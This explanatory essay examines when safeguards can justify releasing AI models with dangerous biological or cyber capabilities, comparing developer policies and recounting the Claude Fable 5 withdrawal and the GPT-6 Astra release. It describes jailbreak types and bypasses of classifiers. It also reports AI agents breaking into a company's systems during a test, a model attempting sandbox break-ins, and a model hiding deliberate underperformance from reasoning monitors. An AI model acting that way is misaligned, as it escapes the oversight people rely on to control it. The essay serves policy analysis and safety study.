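# When safeguards can justify releasing an AI model with dangerous capabilities

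## What does it mean to credit a safeguard?

To credit a safeguard is to count its expected effect as a reason to judge a release acceptable. Companies that build large AI models usually test a new one for dangerous abilities before they release it, above all for the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. Suppose the tests show that a person with ill intent and ordinary training could get serious help from the model. The model would also be useful to programmers, students, doctors and many other customers, and its developer wants to sell it. The developer can hold the model back, or it can sell the model with filters, identity checks and usage rules that stop people from getting the dangerous help. It credits these safeguards if it argues that they make the sale acceptable.

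A safeguard here is any measure that keeps users from getting dangerous help from a model. Raw capability is what the model can do without refusals or filters on its answers. Developers can measure it on a version trained to answer every request. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

A model's help is dangerous only if it provides uplift, meaning that it raises a person's chance of causing harm above what it would be without the model. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The result can depend on the baseline, which is the set of tools the person is assumed to have without the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the tools of 2023 as its baseline for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). For failures of its cyber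 safeguards, it has since proposed using the tools that exist on the day of the assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Tricking a model into finding that flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021, when (by assumption) no other tool could find it, but rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

Developers try to set capability thresholds in advance. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger protection. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for the weapons just listed when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy them. This definition is not precise enough to design a test from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that evaluators using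 a similar definition must still decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons are in scope.

### Two arguments for release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds.

One kind rests on the inability argument, that the model is safe to release because it cannot give dangerous help even without safeguards. The evidence comes from tests of raw capability. Evaluators give the model multiple-choice questions, have experts score its free-form answers, assign it practical tasks, or run trials in which people attempt something difficult with its help. These tests are all proxies, because nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon. Evaluators instead pick tasks that should correlate with that ability and see whether the model fails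 them.

A model's failure on a test is evidence of inability only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out its best performance. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, using techniques such as giving the model software tools and letting it reason step by step. A decision to release the model based on the earlier score would have relied on a large underestimate of its abilities. The inability argument is simpler than its rival, but it still requires a judgement about whether the testing was thorough enough.

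If a developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to give dangerous help, it can argue that safeguards will keep users from getting that help. This is the safeguard argument, which Shah and colleagues call a control safety case. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the case of a hypothetical developer whose tests have already confirmed meaningful uplift. The developer tries to show that the model with its safeguards carries about as much risk as a less capable model would with none. This comparison is perhaps the most exact way to define crediting a safeguard, because it treats the protection as offsetting some of the model's capability.

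The offset depends on several conditions. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the people who test the safeguards must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, and their test requests must resemble what real attackers would ask. The tested safeguards must be no stronger than the ones customers will encounter. The developer must keep them running for as long as the model is on sale, and must notice and repair any weakening before the risk exceeds the agreed level. An inability argument doesn't need these conditions because it concerns the model itself. It holds wherever the model is run, at least until better techniques draw more out of it. A safeguard argument covers the model only as one company runs it, so it no longer applies to anyone who obtains the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

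Some measures can count both as safeguards and as reductions in capability. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the governance research group GovAI, lists the filtering of training data among current safeguard practices. Filtering out dangerous material is meant to lower the model's raw capability, and if it works, the developer can again use the inability argument. Under the strict test that Shah and colleagues propose, an ability is completely removed only if restoring it would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. In 2025 they judged that methods for removing abilities from a finished model did not yet meet this test, though partial suppression could still help where the developer keeps the weights to itself.

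Developers have accepted both arguments in their policies. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below a threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

### One request and the layers it meets

Take a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. What stands in the way?

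The first obstacle can be an identity check when a person opens an account, before they ask the model anything. In the scheme that Clymer and colleagues sketch, users must prove their identity through something like a government login service, so that a person who loses one account has trouble opening another. Someone can pass the check with a borrowed or stolen identity, and a genuine identity document reveals little about its owner's plans. Identity checks can also widen access. Under vetted access, a developer gives a less restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain filters on this basis. The exemption makes those organisations' login credentials worth stealing, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked ones on black markets.

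Next the request goes to an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads it and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how staff built the company's own classifiers. They wrote down which uses were prohibited, borderline or clearly fine, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. A classifier can miss a dangerous request, particularly one that looks innocent when read alone, and it can block a harmless one. Making it stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Some developers deliberately set a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

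A request that passes reaches the model, where refusal training should take effect. The developer has shown the model dangerous requests with suitable refusals, or pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better, until it declines such requests by itself. But the model keeps the dangerous knowledge, so a user who gets past the refusal can still use it. Shah and colleagues cite research in which this kind of training formed only a thin wrapper around what the model had learned before. They doubt that training alone can ever make a model fully resistant. Image recognition researchers have largely failed to solve a comparable problem after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

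If the model does answer, an output classifier reads the answer together with the request, so it can catch a dangerous reply to a question that looked harmless. It can block the reply, or the system can fall back to a less capable model to handle the request. A classifier that runs while the customer waits has to be fast and use little compute, which limits how thorough it can be.

Slower systems review the records afterwards. They detect more than the real-time classifiers because they have more time, although data retention limits and privacy rules restrict what they may examine. By then the user has already received the dangerous answer, but later monitoring can still measure how often the other layers fail, help the developer fix them, and identify the user.

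The last layer is enforcement of the usage policy. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In egregious cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. A ban does nothing about a user whom no other layer has noticed, and it does little if the user can open a new account in five minutes, so its strength depends on the initial identity check.

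None of these layers is strong enough alone, and developers acknowledge this. Anthropic planned its layers so that each would catch misuse that had slipped past the one before. How much the combination adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. Suppose that three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Shah and colleagues expect a result between these two cases, since different techniques tend to fail in somewhat different ways, but they knew of no research that had measured the gain from combining them. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also judged layering much stronger than any single measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*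 (2026) names the shortage of evidence from actual use as a key challenge for policymakers, and adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ enormously in what they unlock, and much of the argument about crediting safeguards depends on this difference. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about a model whose cyber safeguards had come under government scrutiny, sorts jailbreaks by reach. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that were blocked as a safety margin and were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

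Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that rewrites any question so that the guarded model responds as an unrestricted one would. Real jailbreaks meet this definition to varying degrees. Some work on most but not all questions in a field, and some get answers with details missing or wrong. Anthropic therefore worries most about what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work across a field and largely preserve the quality of the answers.

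Breadth matters so much in biology because of how an attacker is expected to work. After consulting specialists, Anthropic concluded that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that yields one answer and then stops working would not help much. When it introduced these protections in 2025, Anthropic therefore did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to keep users from extracting single facts that anyone can look up. This view of the attacker could be wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might get a useful plan from one short session and carry it out without further help, and that its protection against such an attacker was weaker.

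In cybersecurity, a single answer can help an attacker much more. One previously unknown flaw in widely used software might be all the attacker needs, and Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks lets assessors raise the rating for such a finding even when the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. A safeguard may therefore deserve less credit against some kinds of attack than against others.

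Crediting a safeguard has to mean making a claim about how much work an attacker must do and how many attackers will give up, rather than claiming that nobody will ever get through. Anthropic itself says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time. How exact the claim must be is disputed. Clymer and colleagues want a number for expected harm, to compare with a limit set in advance. Anthropic held in its 2025 report that nobody could yet give such numbers with confidence, and interpreted its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm.

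### Why the question became practical in 2025

For years developers hardly needed any of this, because the inability argument was enough. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues still wrote that, on early evidence, existing models did not meaningfully add to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. But that argument was already weakening. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that several evaluations put its models on the verge of its "high risk" threshold, and Anthropic as seeing a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards.

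Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some of the outside specialists who tested it told the company that it behaved fundamentally differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model under the stronger protections as a precaution. Testing for dangerous abilities takes longer as a model nears the threshold, so a developer may well have to decide on a release before it knows whether the model has crossed it.

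By June 2026, Anthropic had released the same underlying model as two products that differed mainly in their safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards.

Some argue that decisions about releasing a model with dangerous capabilities can rely only on findings about its raw capability, because a safeguard that has stopped every tester so far may fail against the next attacker. Others argue that the relevant risk is that of the product people can actually use, including its safeguards.

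## What do current rules allow safeguards to offset?

Under most current rules, a developer may release an AI model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough. The rules differ in how they define good enough, and they leave much of that judgement to the developer.

Developers wrote most of these rules themselves. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a published safety policy in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by then. All twelve include safeguards on deployment, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine also state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. These conditions apply when a model has dangerous capabilities before suitable safeguards are ready. Meta, for example, commits to stop developing a model at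 its critical risk level if it cannot mitigate the risk. Such a halt can end once the safeguards are ready, so it does not permanently rule out any capability.

Google DeepMind builds the same condition into its definition of a threshold. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as METR quotes it, a critical capability level is one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the first level if, compared with a world without generative AI, it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The framework includes conditions for halting release and development. Like the other eleven companies, Google DeepMind also states an intention to have internal and external oversight of the policy, but this is not a promise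 to let outsiders decide.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers similar discretion. Under its Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code define their own tiers of systemic risk. They must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. This requirement does not by itself bar a release. Companies may also build risk estimates into the tiers. These estimates can take safeguards into account, whereas a tier based only on capability stays the same however well a company guards the model.

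### Anthropic's standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had more detailed criteria to meet when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* paired each capability threshold with required safeguards. For a model at the weapons threshold these were the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standards, one for the security of the weights and one for deployment. The deployment standard called for measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. To show that it had such measures, Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria:

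- make a compelling case that it had sufficiently mapped the ways an adversary could cause a catastrophe with the model;
- build several layers of defence;
- show through red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools;
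- show that it would find and repair jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from meaningfully adding to an adversary's ability;
- specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range, and review the system regularly;
- set criteria for giving trusted users a less restricted version, with other controls that provide equal assurance;
- document how the model meets all of this when it runs on a partner company's systems.

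Phrases such as "highly unlikely" and "promptly enough" are open to interpretation, and Anthropic itself interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others could read the standard more strictly, as covering unlikely paths too or as requiring safeguards that never fail, but it rejected both readings. It argued that the policy's provisions for monitoring and quick repair imply that attackers will sometimes challenge the defences. It also argued that stricter measures would be too burdensome for what they achieved and could draw effort away from other work on reducing risk. Finally, it said that almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and that it had wanted the standard to end that.

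The point about repair is sound, because a rule about how quickly a company fixes jailbreaks makes little sense if there can never be any to fix. But it doesn't show how unlikely a path must be before the company may leave it out. To decide that, Anthropic relied on its own judgement and the specialists it had consulted.

The decision on Opus 4 followed from this interpretation. Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution and, as its policy required, set out its case in a safeguards report, which lists the findings and measures it relied on for each criterion. For layered defence, it cited refusal training and classifiers on both requests and answers. It also had several ways to detect jailbreaks that got past all of these, including rewards for people who reported one. Based on red-teaming results, Anthropic concluded that universal jailbreaks would now be significantly harder for attackers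 to develop or obtain.

Anthropic judged for itself whether the safeguards met the standard, though outsiders contributed to this case. The consultancy Deloitte and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, advised on the threats, and external partners helped test the system shortly before release. The public can check only part of Anthropic's reasoning because the published report leaves out sensitive and proprietary material. For two of the seven criteria, the mapping of threats and the use of partners' systems, Anthropic kept the details internal. It committed to reassessing its case at least once a year. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

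Under this policy, a more capable model would have needed stronger safeguards but could still have qualified for release. METR quotes a higher weapons threshold from version 2.2, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The policy provided that the safeguards required at each threshold should reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026, so the criteria above governed Opus 4 but not necessarily its successors.

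### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote its current levels before it needed them. When it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it still considered its most advanced models too weak to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

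A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. A model reaches the Critical level when it opens a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal.

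Before OpenAI releases a model it rates High, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, safeguards must also do this during development. OpenAI lists three claims that can support a finding that safeguards meet this standard: that malicious users cannot access the dangerous capability, that monitoring will stop them before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, or that the people with access will not use it for harm. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effect and what level it should reach, but the framework itself sets no numerical targets.

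The 2025 version also moved away from testing safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method OpenAI now called flawed. OpenAI gave no reason, but one obvious flaw is that a model may refuse a plainly worded test question and still answer an attacker who uses a jailbreak.

At OpenAI, staff first compile a Safeguards Report, which covers how harm could occur, the evidence on each safeguard and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protection. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and can accept any residual risk. The same person appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI commits to outside testing only if it thinks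 that the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

Whether safeguards are sufficient can also depend on competitors. The advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI set these conditions to avoid a race to the bottom, but the clause could still let OpenAI accept a safeguard that would have been insufficient before the competitor's release.

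The framework comes closest to a ban at the Critical level, where OpenAI was to halt further development, but only until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August, after several days of test results, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools).

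OpenAI was already dealing with an accident in which other OpenAI agents, while taking a test of hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

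OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. Results were more mixed at Irregular, an outside security laboratory. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical label would have been debatable on Irregular's results alone, but OpenAI chose it even though it brought heavier obligations.

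OpenAI then had to conclude that its safeguards were sufficient against two risks. One was that a malicious user would get Astra to build an attack. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models, compared with 59% for its predecessor. It also used classifiers and later reviews of accounts, and applied stricter refusals to accounts that looked risky. It restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one evaluation in the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept attacks in its ordinary form and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

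The other risk was that Astra would do harm without anyone asking it to. After the Hugging Face accident, OpenAI built a test that offered models a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of runs and Astra in none. As a second layer, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work.

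Astra made these monitors harder to rely on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. In one experiment in the system card, testers told the models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, but fewer than 11% with Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had little time and did not test whether Astra actually did so.

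OpenAI answered that it had found evasion mostly when it asked the model to attempt it, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is a fair reply about how the model tends to behave, but it also means that the release relied more heavily on tests of Astra's behaviour, because monitoring offered less protection if those tests were misleading. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

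Four private firms with special access also tested the safeguards for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with building attacks, and the company added mitigations. The Safeguards Report then went to the Safety Advisory Group. After the group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

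It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its rule about halting development. It paused only some of the work on Astra, and it restarted its large training run four days before it formally named the model Critical. In August it was still rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Path to Astra* does state that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out the attacks that define the level, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. If that description counts as the missing standard, OpenAI specified it for a model it had already built and planned to release. On a more favourable view, the pauses served the rule's purpose, because riskier work stopped until the company had decided what protection it needed, but on either view OpenAI judged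 for itself when it had done enough.

### Who judges whether safeguards are sufficient?

A developer that sets, interprets and can revise its own standard may always be able to find its safeguards sufficient. Critics raised parts of this objection as soon as OpenAI published its 2025 framework. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right test for any dangerous capability, and says it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. For example, nobody can work out from the framework whether a refusal rate of 80% on the jailbreak prompts, instead of 91.5%, would have stopped Astra's release.

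A separate worry is that a company can remove a threshold it set in advance, whether or not it has good reason to. The earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk, with its own Critical threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and mostly needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from making its own.

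The developers reply partly that current knowledge is limited. Anthropic chose a qualitative standard because it thought confident numerical estimates were not possible, and it published its interpretation so that others could see its choice. Both companies also expect to learn from experience, which they could not do under rules they could not change.

OpenAI can also point to internal checks and to work it has stopped. Its board can overrule its executives, and any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results. Business Today reported in *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with affected training until that training met the new requirements, however long that took.

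In these two releases, Anthropic applied its stronger standard before it knew it had to, and OpenAI delayed a flagship model and gave it the more demanding label. Companies that treated their standards as a formality would probably have done neither, so the policies do seem to affect when and how models are released. It is harder to show that the policies could stop a release altogether, because in both cases the company that wanted to sell the model also decided when its safeguards were adequate.

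Numerical limits set in advance would answer part of the objection. METR notes that two developers, xAI and Magic, already rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks to assess their models. But a developer that chooses its own number can choose a lenient one, or change it later. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds. A company could therefore comply with the law by setting undemanding thresholds and keeping to them.

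## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn and then restored?

Company policies let the developer decide whether its safeguards are good enough. In June 2026 the US government overruled one such decision. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Officials and Anthropic gave very different accounts of whether the original safeguards had failed.

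### One model, two products

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at hacking. It could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Glasswing began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 more software companies.

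The model that Anthropic released in June was at least roughly as capable as the preview, so the company had to justify the release by its safeguards rather than by reduced capability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that greater confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for the release.

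Anthropic released the model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards, and to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier blocked a request, the system switched to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

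Anthropic published several test results in support of the release. In its cyber evaluations, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody was trying to evade them. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Outside testers who could earn rewards for a universal jailbreak spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. Anthropic also disclosed its least favourable result, which was that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic aimed to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale.

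### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers had an unusually large safety margin. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual-use requests involve work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which would be a crime if the user weren't authorised to do it. Low-risk dual-use requests include finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign requests include debugging and installing patches. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block the first two groups, but they also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

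Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and dangerous requests normally score above 70. If the developer blocks everything above 70, an attacker who disguises a request well enough to score 65 gets an answer. Lowering the threshold to 40 would block that request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. Anthropic accepted more of these false alarms for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

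A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer only requests that fall within the margin, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily release dangerous information. An assessor has to examine the answer itself to tell whether it is dangerous.

### From a bypass to an export ban

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 shortly after the launch, found a way around its cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. It was unclear whether the White House had asked for these tests, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about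 the cyber capabilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

Sources told Axios that at least five other companies also called officials (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Accounts of the next day, 12 June, conflict. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

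The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to provide it to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the US and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

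Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The bypass cannot explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass. Anthropic protected that model by choosing who could use it, and officials already doubted those choices. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source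 close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government seems to have lost confidence in Anthropic's vetting of partners as well as in its classifiers.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also poor for other reasons. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports one source's view that this poor relationship may have mattered more than the security risk.

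### What did the bypass unlock?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a small number of minor, previously known flaws that other public models could discover without any bypass. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It had given the same tasks to weaker models, and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to the Mythos models and had only reached into the safety margin.

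Officials described a much more serious problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which draws heavily on administration sources, reports that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Axios' sources claimed less, saying that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a threat to national security. Amazon's public statement said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

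Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by doing what defenders normally do with AI, and that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She is the closest to an independent reviewer, but she got the report from Anthropic. Anthropic is also the only source for the comparison with weaker models.

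That comparison is good evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that finds easy flaws in one piece of software might find harder ones elsewhere. The demonstration code is also hard to count as part of the safety margin, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The classifiers therefore missed something they were supposed to stop, although the miss probably gave an attacker nothing new if Haiku could write the same code.

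The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on.

### The return of both models

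Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Meanwhile, defenders had lost a useful tool. Kachwala reported on 15 June, in *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models*, that security leaders at Nvidia, Adobe and other large firms had asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to a list of trusted partners without a licence. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, since officials could check a list of organisations. Nobody could check Fable 5's users in the same way,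 so its return depended much more on the classifiers.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said that the department had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models and had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5. He did not say what had changed, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

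The most visible change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. This figure covers one known technique and says little about the next. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. (Anthropic had set the biology safeguards broadly too, and planned to narrow them later.)

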